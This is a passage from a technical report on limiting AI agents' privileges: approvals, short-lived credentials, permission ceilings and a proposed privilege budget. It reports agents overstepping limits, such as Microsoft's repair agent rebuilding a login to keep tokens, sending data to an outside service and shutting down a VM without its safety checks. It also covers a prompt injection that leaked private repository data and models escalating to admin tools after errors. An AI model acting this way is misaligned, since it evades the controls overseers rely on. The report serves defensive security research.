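| Workspace write | Ask on request | The agent works freely in the project folder and asks before it edits elsewhere or uses the network |
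| None | Never ask | The agent has full access without prompts, which OpenAI advises against |

The first and last rows show why the separation is useful. In both, the agent runs without interruptions, but in one it can't change anything and in the other it can change everything the user can. A single "autonomy" setting would blur that difference. An administrator can also keep prompts for some kinds of request and have Codex refuse others automatically.

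Codex has an automatic reviewer too, but it handles only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as leaving the sandbox. It refuses critical-risk actions, allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation, and blocks the action if the review itself fails. Claude Code's classifier may also review shell commands that stay inside the sandbox, which gives it more chances to catch mistakes but also to block harmless work.

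The cloud version of Codex ties some access to the setup stage, when the agent's environment can use the network to install software and can hold secrets such as keys. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent works offline unless someone has enabled internet access. This access works much like a lease, except that it expires when the stage ends instead of at a set time.

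OpenAI (2026) describes how the company runs Codex internally. Its network policy allows expected addresses, blocks certain others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Users can't override administrators' rules. Codex logs each approval and network decision, and the security team compares these logs with alerts from its endpoint software. The alerts show that something odd happened, and the logs help show what the user had asked for. This partly addresses the visibility problem with Cowork.

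### Whether each exception needs its own approval

OpenAI's staff can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* advises against the second option. It recommends a fresh approval every time an action such as a network connection would break the isolation rules, and says that "allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." The allowlist problem in Cowork supports this, because a second request to an approved address may do something quite different from the first.

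NVIDIA acknowledges that more approvals also mean more fatigue. Rough estimates using the rates from Anthropic's tester study suggest that neither approving every request nor approving each address once protects the user much. Suppose an agent makes 60 network requests to six addresses, and a malicious request arrives after 50 others. If the user has to approve every request, they have about a 5% chance of refusing the malicious one. If they approve each address once, they see only six prompts and have about a 17% chance of refusing a malicious request to a new address, but one to an approved address would go through unseen.

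NVIDIA's advice on manual approval makes more sense as the last of four tiers. The company deploying the agent first sets a denylist that no user can override. The agent can then write freely in its workspace, except to configuration files, and run a few specific operations from an allowlist. Everything else is blocked unless the user approves it case by case. NVIDIA wants manual approval to be "an infrequently-used fallback", and if the first three tiers fit the work, prompts might be rare enough for developers to have time to read each one.

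Agents can change their own restrictions by editing their configuration files, so NVIDIA doesn't let an agent write to those files even with the user's approval. The user has to make any change by hand. Auto mode's hard denies, which include sending code or secrets to outside parties, are similar but apply only to the classifier. The classifier should never approve these actions, but the user can still leave auto mode and allow them.

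Claude Code can now approve exceptions separately without asking a person each time. In manual mode, as Anthropic documented it in mid-2026, approving a new address added it to the allowed list for future commands. In auto mode, by November, the agent had to name the addresses a sandboxed command needed, and the classifier reviewed them together with the command. Approval opens those addresses for that command only, which is close to what NVIDIA asks for. In the tester study, the classifier's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length. But the classifier makes systematic mistakes that reviewing each request afresh won't fix, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

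Neither company describes a cap on how many exceptions an agent can receive in a session. The tester study suggests one reason for a cap, even if each exception is low-risk. A limit of ten prompts, for example, would keep the user within the range where people still read some of them. An agent that reached the limit would have to finish the job inside the sandbox or wait for someone to adjust its baseline.

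## Temporary elevation for agents that operate cloud systems

An agent that operates a cloud system can shut down a machine that customers are using, whereas a coding agent mostly changes files that a developer can restore from version control. The cloud agent reads logs and settings almost constantly but only occasionally needs to change something, so it is a good candidate for just-in-time access. It stays at a mostly read-only baseline and leases elevated privileges for one job at a time. This takes five steps.

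1. The agent requests an action and names the target and the reason.
2. Code outside the agent checks the request against a policy, then refuses it, allows it or asks a person.
3. If the answer is yes, an identity service issues a short-lived credential for that action.
4. A tool uses the credential, and the system logs what it did.
5. The credential expires, and the agent returns to its baseline.

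### What went wrong with Microsoft's repair agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent does site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. An alert, a failed deployment or a schedule can start it. It looks for the cause of a problem in logs and metrics, and it can make repairs such as restarting a service, adding copies of an app or shutting down a virtual machine. Microsoft's *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) describes four incidents, none involving an attacker, that led the company to redesign the agent.

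In an early test, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent read its own source code, reconstructed the login process, got a researcher to complete a login, and saved the new tokens for reuse. These included a refresh token, which can obtain further tokens, so the agent's temporary access became nearly standing access. In another case, the agent had to read a screenshot but had no image tool, so it sent the picture to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. It also found a credential in a customer's code, repeated it in its report on the problem, and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it.

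In the fourth incident, the agent had instructions to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent relied on its memory of an earlier safe shutdown and shut the machine down instead of stopping. It had valid authority to do this, and the approval policy didn't cover the path it used.

Microsoft originally ran the agent's control software, its credentials and the code it wrote on one machine, so the agent could read or interfere with the software that was supposed to restrain it. Requiring human approval for every meaningful action leaves a person operating the system one click at a time, and that person may well stop reading the prompts. Approving only the overall plan doesn't solve this, because the agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident and change its plan between any two of them.

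### Credentials that work for one call

The agent's reasoning now runs separately from its tools and the code it writes, which run in a small virtual machine with no outbound network access by default. When a tool such as git requests a credential, it receives a placeholder that is useless elsewhere. The tool sends its request with the placeholder to a proxy outside the virtual machine. The proxy checks that the placeholder belongs to the current tool call, matches the destination and operation, and hasn't been used before. It then substitutes a short-lived credential and forwards the request. For example, a placeholder for pushing one branch to one repository can't be used to push to another repository.

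Microsoft argues that an allowlist of destinations wouldn't be enough, because a thief may want to use a stolen credential at GitHub or Azure, which the agent has to reach anyway. Microsoft's *Security overview* calls credential theft "structurally impossible" under this design. That claim is too strong, because it holds only if the proxy and the identity service have no flaws. A permitted command can also return a password or key as ordinary data. In August 2026 Microsoft was still piloting a filter to remove such secrets before the model sees them.

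### One repair from alert to expiry

Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two permission levels that an agent's owner can choose between, Reader and Privileged. Reader covers diagnosis, and Privileged adds roles that can modify resources of the types the agent manages.

Suppose an online shop's checkout slows down and an alert starts an agent at the Reader level. The agent queries the logs under its own identity and concludes that the checkout app needs four copies instead of two. It tries to add two more, but its identity has no permission to change the app. The platform shows an approval prompt with the details of the operation. Only a user with the SRE Agent Administrator role and a work account can approve it. If one does, the operation runs with that user's permissions. The platform doesn't keep the user's credentials afterwards, and the agent goes back to its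 own identity.

This exception has a reason, a scope, a holder and an approver, and it ends when the operation finishes rather than at a set time. But the agent acts with the administrator's authority, which probably covers much more than scaling one app, so the risk depends largely on how strictly the platform limits the call.

If the alert comes at three in the morning, the repair has to wait for an administrator. That gives a busy team a reason to choose the Privileged level, where the agent has standing access to make changes. Its identity tokens still expire after about an hour, but the software renews them automatically. The expiry limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but it doesn't make the agent's own access temporary if the agent can always get a new one.

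The Reader level also isn't quite read-only, because both levels normally let the agent acknowledge and close alerts across the customer's whole subscription, the account that holds its Azure resources. An agent could mistakenly close an alert about a real fault.

Microsoft's August article describes a rule under which the agent can read freely, a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions. The documentation describes an Autonomous mode, in which the agent makes changes under its own identity, so the rule may not apply in every configuration.

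Microsoft is building a more selective check that would score each change by the operation, the target and the evidence for it. Restarting a disposable test machine could go ahead if the evidence was current, while a shutdown with missing safety checks would go to a person. This check should have stopped the fourth incident if it covered the path the agent used. Microsoft calls this layer the least settled part of its design and gives no test results for it. It also says it recently closed a gap that let the agent carry out a blocked action through a different tool.

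### A ceiling the agent can't raise

Some cloud agents can edit permissions, so they could grant themselves more. AWS's guidance for agents on its cloud, *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, recommends putting a permission boundary on every agent's role. The boundary limits what the role can ever do, because an action is allowed only if it is in both the role's own policy and the boundary.

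For example, suppose the boundary permits reading, restarting and scaling, and the agent's policy permits only reading. An injected instruction gets the agent to rewrite its policy so that it can also restart services and delete databases. AWS would still refuse the deletion because it is outside the boundary, but would now allow the restart. The agent can therefore still grant itself any permission within the boundary. It also must not be able to change the boundary itself.

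For work below the ceiling, AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, each limited to the permissions one task requires, and just-in-time elevation that ends when the operation does. Conditions can also restrict a credential to a region, a time of day or a private network, which makes a stolen copy less useful. AWS warns against granting a permission every time an agent gets an access error, because nobody revokes those grants later. It recommends a quarterly review to remove unused permissions, but an unnecessary grant made just after one review could last three months. The guidance includes no measurements of how well these practices work.

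### A Kubernetes design with caps on changes

Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across many machines. *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, by the independent researcher Podala Narasimha (October 2026), proposes a design for agents that operate it. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely, so every limit has to work even if the agent tries to get around it. The agent can't contact the Kubernetes control interface directly. Instead, it sends each tool call to a gateway, which applies a policy based on the kind of tool and the environment.

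| Kind of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (suggest or rehearse a change) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges the proposal |
| Act (make a change) | Automatic | Notify | Approval |
| Destructive (delete) | Approval | Approval | Refused |

Under the "propose" row, the agent can handle most repairs without elevated privilege. It writes the change and a person applies it, so the change has a history and can be undone.

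When an action needs approval, the gateway holds the call and shows an engineer the requester, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the result. It ties the approval to a hash, a short code computed from the tool's name and arguments. If the engineer approves a restart of the checkout service and the agent then submits a restart of the payments service, the hash doesn't match and the approval doesn't apply. Approvals also expire, but Podala Narasimha doesn't say that each one works only once, so an agent might be able to repeat the same restart until the approval expires. Microsoft's single-use placeholders prevent this kind of reuse.

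The design also gives each agent and session budgets for tool calls, changes per time window, model usage and spending. The budget for changes is an exception budget in this report's sense, but it is only proposed, and the paper doesn't suggest numbers. The main purpose of limiting changes is to stop runaway repairs. If a database fault keeps crashing the checkout service, an agent might restart the service every minute and make the outage worse. With a cap of, say, three changes an hour to any one service, the agent could restart it only three times in an hour instead of sixty.

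A circuit breaker can stop the agent sooner and hand the incident to a person. It trips after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated policy denials, or when a change doesn't improve the measurement that triggered the alert. Repeated denials may mean that someone has hijacked the agent. But a hijacked agent gets no denials if it stays within its permissions, so checking the measurement may be more useful against harmful actions that the policy allows.

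None of this has experimental support yet. Podala Narasimha traces four attacks through the design on paper and reports no measured attack rates, delays or costs. Testing would be worthwhile, because the sample code doesn't fully match the design. One sample rule is supposed to make Kubernetes reject dangerous changes if the gateway fails. As printed, it covers only accounts in the agents' own section of the system, but the changes arrive from tool servers in another section. According to the architecture description, the rules should cover both. The sample gateway policy also refuses restarts in development, although the table allows them automatically.

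### Progent and changes to an agent's permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as "send Slack messages only to alice". Forbid rules take effect first, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and suggests changes as the agent gathers information. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model suggests adding tools to read emails and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model suggests limiting posts to that account. If one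 of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model may suggest allowing that too.

Progent uses a solver, a program that can prove logical statements, to compare the old and new rules. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent accepts a new policy *P*′ automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one. In the example, limiting posts to one account goes through automatically, while adding the email tools and allowing the forward both need approval. The solver can't tell that the first request is legitimate and the second is an attack. It only makes sure that neither takes effect unnoticed.

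Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. These tests approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so the improvement came from the rules the model wrote, not human judgement. The first set of rules alone cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted more attacks on its own, and adding Progent cut its rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

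The rate fell to zero with manual approval, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never allow unrestricted payments and would reject any malicious recipient. Claude Code's users, who approved more than nine in ten prompts, might not do as well. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, though, which would leave a reviewer more time for each one.

Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. In a separate test, *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports no successful attacks against Progent, and agents under attack completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks. Those figures alone don't show how many failures Progent caused.

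### Write channels on a scientific instrument

The Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, uses agents to help run experiments. Its instruments are controlled through named channels that hold values such as a motor's position or a detector's setting. Because a bad write can damage equipment, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway would let the agent read a chosen set of channels and write only to those a particular workflow needs. The agent couldn't get around this by changing its own code or running a different script. Write access would stay open after the work ended unless someone set up the gateway to close it.

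This gateway is a recommendation, but the facility already uses some related controls. One tool server sends agents' commands to a queue that runs a single operation at a time. If an agent tries to move a motor during a scan, the queue rejects the command, but it can't detect commands that reach the instrument by another route. The tool server also has no approval step of its own, so the hardware moves without review unless the software that runs the agent asks a person first.

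Agents have mostly read-only access to the particle accelerator, which has a few million channels and serves every experiment. The Osprey platform checks each write against an allowlist of channels and a limit for each channel. Du and colleagues say that agents can currently write to the accelerator only during well-defined measurement procedures.

### Misuse before a lease expires

A lease limits how long an agent can do harm, but it doesn't prevent harm during that time. Microsoft's agent had valid authority when it shut down the virtual machine, and a single-use credential would have allowed the same command. At one tool call every two seconds, even the shortest session that AWS recommends is long enough for 450 calls.

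In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says that neither short-lived credentials nor proxies stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. In the costliest agent incident he had seen that year, agents on one engineer's account spent about $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in 36 hours. At that rate, a 15-minute lease would have limited the spending to about $3,500, as long as the agents couldn't keep renewing the lease. A short lease also limits spending better than it limits most other harm, since an agent can delete a database in seconds.

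Narrower leases help more than shorter ones when a single action can do the damage. Thakker recommends separate permissions for proposing an infrastructure change and applying it, so that a hijacked agent that can only propose changes can't alter the system. Progent's rules can limit a payment tool to one recipient, but they can't help when the attacker wants something the task already permits. Shi and colleagues excluded two such attacks from their AgentDojo tests. In these attacks, a hostile message persuades the agent to book a different but real hotel.

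Some harm also outlasts the lease. Thakker points out that a hijacked agent may have written an instruction into its memory or a shared configuration file, where the next session will read it. Revoking the credential doesn't remove that instruction, so someone has to check and clean everything the agent could write to. This takes much less work if the lease covered one file instead of a whole system, which is a reason to deduct more from the budget for broad leases, as the proposal in the next section does.

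## A budget on the authority an agent holds over time

Elastic least privilege is a design that gives an agent a budget for holding elevated privilege. Every minute of elevated privilege uses some of the budget, and more powerful access uses it faster, so a 20-minute lease on a whole cloud system uses more than a 20-minute lease on one file. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, three researchers in Manchester, proposed the design in October 2026 in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. It has not been deployed, and its worked figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the model.

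The design draws on the earlier risk budgets for human staff, but the prospect of an audit does not deter an agent, so the budget has to cut off access automatically.

### Why one fixed permission doesn't fit

The running example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub. If the user logs it in with GitHub's older, broad type of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools that work on every repository the user can access, and 16 of them can make changes. To summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, it needs two read-only tools.

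Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how an attacker can use authority that an agent holds but doesn't need for its task. The security company planted a malicious issue in a public repository on a demonstration account, then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, fetched data from the account's private repositories, including the account holder's salary and plans to move abroad, and published it in a public pull request (a proposed code change). The tool server's code had no flaw, and the token permitted every call. The agent's software asked for confirmation of each call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "always allow".

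A token that could only read that one repository would have prevented the leak. But the user's next task may require writing code to fix a failing build, and the one after that may involve another repository. Invariant Labs suggested limiting an agent to one repository per session, which blocks this leak but also any job that spans two repositories. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa instead want access to grow and shrink with the task.

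### Baseline, envelope and ceiling

In this design, an agent holds its baseline permissions without using any of its budget. Its owner also sets an envelope, which is the most authority the agent can obtain without a change of policy. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling. A trusted program called the issuer, which the language model cannot control, checks each request against these limits and hands out short-lived credentials.

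The worked example has 50 repositories. The user maintains one public repository, A, and contributes to another, D. The other 48 are the user's own private repositories. The baseline lets the agent read issues on A and D. The envelope covers reading and writing code in all 50 repositories and opening pull requests. The ceiling forbids deletions, administrative changes and one combination of properties.

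Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) argues that, until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working unsupervised should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An email assistant with all three can read a stranger's message, follow the hidden instruction in it and forward the whole inbox. Removing any one property prevents this attack. If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

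In the GitHub example, public issues are untrusted input, the private repositories hold private data, and writing to a public repository is an external channel. In the elastic design, a session keeps these properties even after the access that created them has ended. Closing a private repository doesn't remove its contents from the agent's context, so the agent still mustn't publish anything.

This reasoning is weaker for the external channel, because nothing can leave through a closed channel. Meta would let an agent browse the web first and then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. The elastic design would block that sequence, so it is probably stricter than necessary.

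### What a minute of access costs

At any moment, the agent uses its budget at the rate

*ρ* = *s* × (*h*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> + …),

with one term in the brackets for each elevated grant it holds. *ρ* is the cost rate in units per minute.

*w* is the grant's power weight. The suggested weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or permissions). Each repository counts separately, so read access to eight repositories has a weight of 8.

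*s* is a multiplier that rises as the session gets closer to the ceiling. The researchers call it stiffness and define it as

*s* = 1 ÷ (1 − *φ*),

where *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. If the ceiling forbids several combinations, the highest share counts. Under the Rule of Two, one property out of three gives *s* = 1.5 and two give *s* = 3. With all three the price would be infinite, but the issuer refuses such a request before it calculates any price.

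*h* is a surcharge for repeated requests, which the researchers call hardening. It is

*h* = 1 + *λ* × (the sum of 2<sup>−*a*/*T*</sup> over all earlier requests),

where *a* is the age of each earlier request. In the example *λ* is 0.25 and *T* is 30 minutes, so a request from a moment ago adds 0.25 to the factor and one from half an hour ago adds 0.125. Refused requests count too. The issuer fixes each grant's surcharge when it makes the grant.

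The multiplier applies to everything the agent holds above its baseline. If the agent is reading private code and asks for something that brings it closer to the ceiling, its access to the private code also uses more of the budget. A simple count of grants would not reflect that extra risk. Asking for a combination in small steps doesn't use less of the budget, because the amount used depends on what the agent holds in total.

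An administrator chooses the weights, which don't measure the chance or size of a loss. They can also fail to reflect how much a permission gives access to. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft publishes for Graph, the interface to its office and directory services. Either of two permissions is enough to list and create certain access grants. One covers 355 endpoints, or individual operations, and the other covers 11, yet Microsoft's four-level scale puts both at level 4. On GitHub, counting each repository separately avoids some of this problem. Where a platform offers only coarse permissions, the issuer would have to count everything each one gives access to.

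About 30% of the Graph tasks that Xu generated have no single smallest grant. One option may allow more operations overall, while another allows more operations that change data. The choice then depends on which risk the administrator weighted more heavily when setting how much of the budget each option uses.

### Leases, refills and an empty budget

Every elevated grant is a lease with a maximum length of 60 minutes divided by its weight, so a read grant can last an hour and a write grant 20 minutes. The agent can release a grant early, which stops the charge at once. Early release is voluntary, so a careless agent may keep access it no longer needs until the lease expires. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a stricter monitor for coding agents, PORTICO, which withdraws a temporary grant as soon as the subtask that justified it closes.

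The example's budget holds at most 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. The issuer grants access only if the budget could last ten minutes at the new rate of use without a refill. Otherwise, the request goes to the owner, who can approve a top-up that covers only the named access in that session and task. When the budget reaches zero, the issuer revokes all access above the baseline. Sub-agents share their parent agent's budget, so an agent can't get more units by creating them.

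The tool interface shows the model how much each available tool would add to the rate at which it uses its budget, and how much of the budget unused access is taking up. If the issuer refuses a request, it gives the reason and any alternative that would use less of the budget.

### The limit on exposure

An agent's exposure, measured in weighted minutes, is the sum of each elevated grant's weight multiplied by the minutes the agent holds it. A minute of read access to one repository counts as one weighted minute, and a minute of write access counts as three.

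The limit on exposure follows from simple bookkeeping. What the agent spends in a period can't exceed the opening budget plus the refill and any top-ups, because the budget can't go below zero. Both *s* and *h* are at least 1, so each minute of access costs at least its weight, and the exposure can't exceed the spending. Therefore

exposure ≤ opening budget + refill rate × time + top-ups.

For one hour with a full budget and no top-ups, the limit is

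600 + 5 × 60 = 900 weighted minutes.

That would be enough to read 15 repositories, or write to five, for the whole hour. In the worked example, the practical limit is at most 600 weighted minutes in the hour, because the baseline already includes untrusted input and the multiplier is never below 1.5. Once the agent has read private data, each weighted minute uses at least three units of the budget, so an hour spent entirely in that state allows at most 300 weighted minutes.

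Over longer periods, the refill rate matters more than the opening budget. Reading one private repository uses 3 units a minute, or about 3.25 with the surcharge for hourly renewal, while the budget refills at 5 units a minute. The proposal caps the length of each lease but not the number of renewals, so an agent on a long task could renew this small grant indefinitely, even though the budget still limits its total authority.

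### A build fix for 93 units

In the simulation's first task with elevated access, the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in repository A. The agent can see that reading A's code would use 1.5 units of the budget a minute. Reading and writing together would use 12, because the weight rises from 1 to 4 and the external channel raises the multiplier from 1.5 to 3.

The agent takes read access first and spends six minutes finding the fault. It then requests write access. The earlier request adds a small surcharge, which brings the rate to about 14 units a minute. Six minutes later it has fixed the build and releases both grants. The total is

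6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units.

If the agent had asked for both at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 20 × 12 = 240 units.

Waiting to ask for write access saved 51 units and releasing both permissions early saved the other 96, since an agent that asked for both at the start but released them after 12 minutes would have used 144 units. Most of the saving comes from giving access back, which a monitor like PORTICO could enforce without showing the model any prices.

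The researchers scripted this careful behaviour to illustrate the model. The simulation doesn't test whether a real model would act this way.

### An injected agent meets the ceiling

The second task replays the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated. At minute 90 the agent starts summarising issues in repository D, and one issue contains an instruction to collect and publish the user's private code.

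| Minute | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 92–99 | The agent requests one private repository a minute | The issuer grants eight, and the cost rate climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute |
| 96 | The agent asks to open a pull request on D | The issuer refuses because of the ceiling |
| 100 | The agent requests a ninth private repository | The budget can't support it, so the request goes to the owner |
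| After 100 | The agent requests 21 more | The issuer adds them to the same request |
| 110 | The budget runs out | The issuer revokes all eight grants |
| 125 | The agent asks for a pull request again | The issuer refuses, because the session has already read private data |
| 130 | The owner hasn't answered | The request times out |

The ceiling stopped the disclosure. At minute 96, more than 570 of the budget's 600 units remained, so a budget alone would almost certainly have allowed the pull request. The second refusal also depended on the ceiling, because by then the agent held no private repositories and only the session's history counted against it.

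The budget limited how much private code the agent could hold and for how long. The agent still held each of the eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to read it. By the same arithmetic, an agent without the surcharge could have opened 13 repositories before the budget blocked the next. Batching also helped, because the owner saw one odd request for 22 private repositories during an issue summary instead of 22 separate prompts.

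### What the guarantees depend on

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa prove that the limits hold however the model behaves, provided that four assumptions are true.

The most demanding requirement is coverage, which means that every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer, because the issuer can only count access it has granted. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that coding agents, once installed, routinely inherit any files, credentials and network access available in their environment. A tool server may keep an old token, or an agent may get a more privileged program to act for it. Microsoft's repair agent rebuilt a login process and saved the resulting tokens, none of which an issuer would have counted against the budget. In such a case, the budget could show 600 units unused while the agent had full control of an account.

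The baseline must also comply with the ceiling, and somebody must label every tool's properties correctly. For example, an agent could put private data in the address it asks a web-fetching tool to request. If nobody notices this and the tool has no external-channel label, the forbidden combination would be allowed. The researchers suggest that a language model could propose labels and ordinary software could check them against each tool's permissions and code.

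Finally, credentials must expire with their leases, and the issuer must be able to revoke them within a known delay. GitHub offers app tokens restricted to named repositories, but they last an hour, so a 20-minute write lease would need online revocation or a proxy between the agent and GitHub. The agent can exceed its budget while a revocation takes effect. If cutting off access to eight private repositories took two minutes, the agent could exceed its budget by up to 16 weighted minutes.

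### Why limited exposure can still mean serious harm

The exposure limit doesn't remove the weakness of short leases, because an agent can copy a repository in seconds. The researchers accept this. If misuse of some access can't be undone, they would put that access under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

Time is still a reasonable unit for some risks. If a malicious instruction could arrive at any moment, an agent that holds write access for six minutes is less exposed than one that holds it for 20. This doesn't apply when the instruction itself prompts the agent to request access, as in the second task.

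*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) limits each lease to a fixed number of protected actions instead of minutes, so a fast agent can't take more of them than a slow one. But a single action may still read an entire repository or send a large payment. A budget on effects, covered in the next section, is meant to count the possible loss itself.

### Whether models choose less privilege

An enforced budget limits exposure even if the model ignores how many units each tool uses, but such a model will waste units and have its work interrupted more often. The amount of waste and interruption therefore depends partly on whether models tend to pick the less powerful tool.

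*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eleven models with 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete it. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a busy server, but a second call would have worked. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

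Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Tool failures caused much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool at once in 5 tasks, after one ordinary tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. In one typical case, a small model had to enrol a student in a course. When the enrolment service was briefly unavailable, the model used an administrator's tool that bypassed all the checks.

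Teaching models to refuse harmful requests didn't fix this. After such training, one model's harmful behaviour fell sharply, but its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7% of tasks. Training aimed at privilege worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. The results show that many models respond to a temporary fault by using more power. They don't measure how often deployed agents overreach, because Yang and colleagues built the tools to be interchangeable.

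Xu found much better behaviour in a different test. Six frontier models chose a minimal grant, meaning that no narrower alternative contained in it would have sufficed, in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. However, the models were told to choose the least additional authority, and no tool failed. Recent models can apparently recognise a smaller grant when asked to, but this test doesn't show what they do when they are stuck on a task and nobody has mentioned privilege.

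Parkinson and two other researchers behind the elastic design then tested part of their idea with Mauro Vallati. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, they reran the 544 tasks on eight models and added a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10 to each tool's description. In another condition, they also told the model to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level before escalating. The table gives results for the five larger models. "Early escalation" is the measure Yang and colleagues used, and "safe completion" means finishing the task without any powerful tool.

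| Model | Early escalation: no information / cost / cost and instruction | Safe completion: no information / cost / cost and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% / 19.1% / 2.9% | 18.8% / 21.5% / 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% / 5.7% / 0.9% | 3.9% / 5.7% / 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% / 5.5% / 1.7% | 5.5% / 14.2% / 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% / 2.4% / 0.0% | 50.9% / 52.4% / 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% / 1.1% / 0.9% | 11.9% / 14.7% / 20.0% |

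Showing the cost reduced early escalation by half or more on the first four models, but safe completion hardly changed for most of them. These models tried all three ordinary tools, and after each had failed once, they used a powerful tool. DeepSeek used powerful tools more often overall when it could see the costs, in 71.3% of tasks instead of 62.9%. Adding the instruction helped much more, probably because it told the models to retry. Claude's completion rate was low because, rather than escalate, it usually stopped and reported the errors, which is safe but leaves the task unfinished.

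These results weaken the case for using visible prices alone as a control. They don't settle whether prices would work in the full design, because the models in this test had no budget to lose. Each tool had a fixed price label, but the models weren't charged over time for access they didn't use, and they couldn't give access back. The obvious next experiment is to enforce the budget and compare agents that can see the prices with agents that can't.

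### When the budget blocks legitimate work

An injected agent can deliberately drain the budget and leave the user unable to work. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa reply that this is an attack on availability, not a safety failure, and that an empty budget during an unrelated task is a useful warning. Their reply is fair, but the surcharge makes the interruption worse than an empty budget alone would.

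Suppose the user in the example returns at minute 130 and asks for another build fix. The surcharge still applies in new sessions under the user's credentials, and the attack's refused requests count toward it. If those requests came at one a minute, reading and writing A would now use about 70 units a minute instead of 12. The issuer would require a balance of 700 units, which is more than a full budget. Even if nobody used any units until then, the user wouldn't have enough for the access until about minute 175. A top-up would solve this at once, but somebody has to be there to approve it. It would also be sensible to clear the surcharge once the owner has confirmed an attack.

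A budget can also be too small for ordinary work or too large to discourage anything. An old complaint is that budgets deter people from necessary access. In response, the researchers send requests that exceed the budget to the owner instead of refusing them. How well this works depends on how often requests go to the owner, and the researchers have no data on that. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of least-privilege systems should report wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Nobody has yet measured any of these for the elastic design.

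The ceiling causes a different problem because no top-up can override it. A developer may have a good reason to move code from a private repository to a public one after reading public issues. Starting a new session doesn't help if it needs the same three properties. The researchers suggest either an exception that the owner approves for a single use, or a trusted process that cleans the material and hands it to a separate session. The exception conflicts with their guarantee that no session ever violates the ceiling, so a working version would need to define who can grant it and how the issuer records it.

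Visible prices can help an attacker too. If reading one repository has a higher price than reading another, an injected agent can infer which holds private data. The researchers suggest showing rough price bands instead of exact figures. In a small part of the follow-up study, with 100 tasks and two small models, bands of low, medium and high reduced early escalation at least as much as exact prices did. Bands might therefore reveal less without losing the benefit, although an attacker could still learn something from the difference between "low" and "high".

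### Moving recurring access into the baseline

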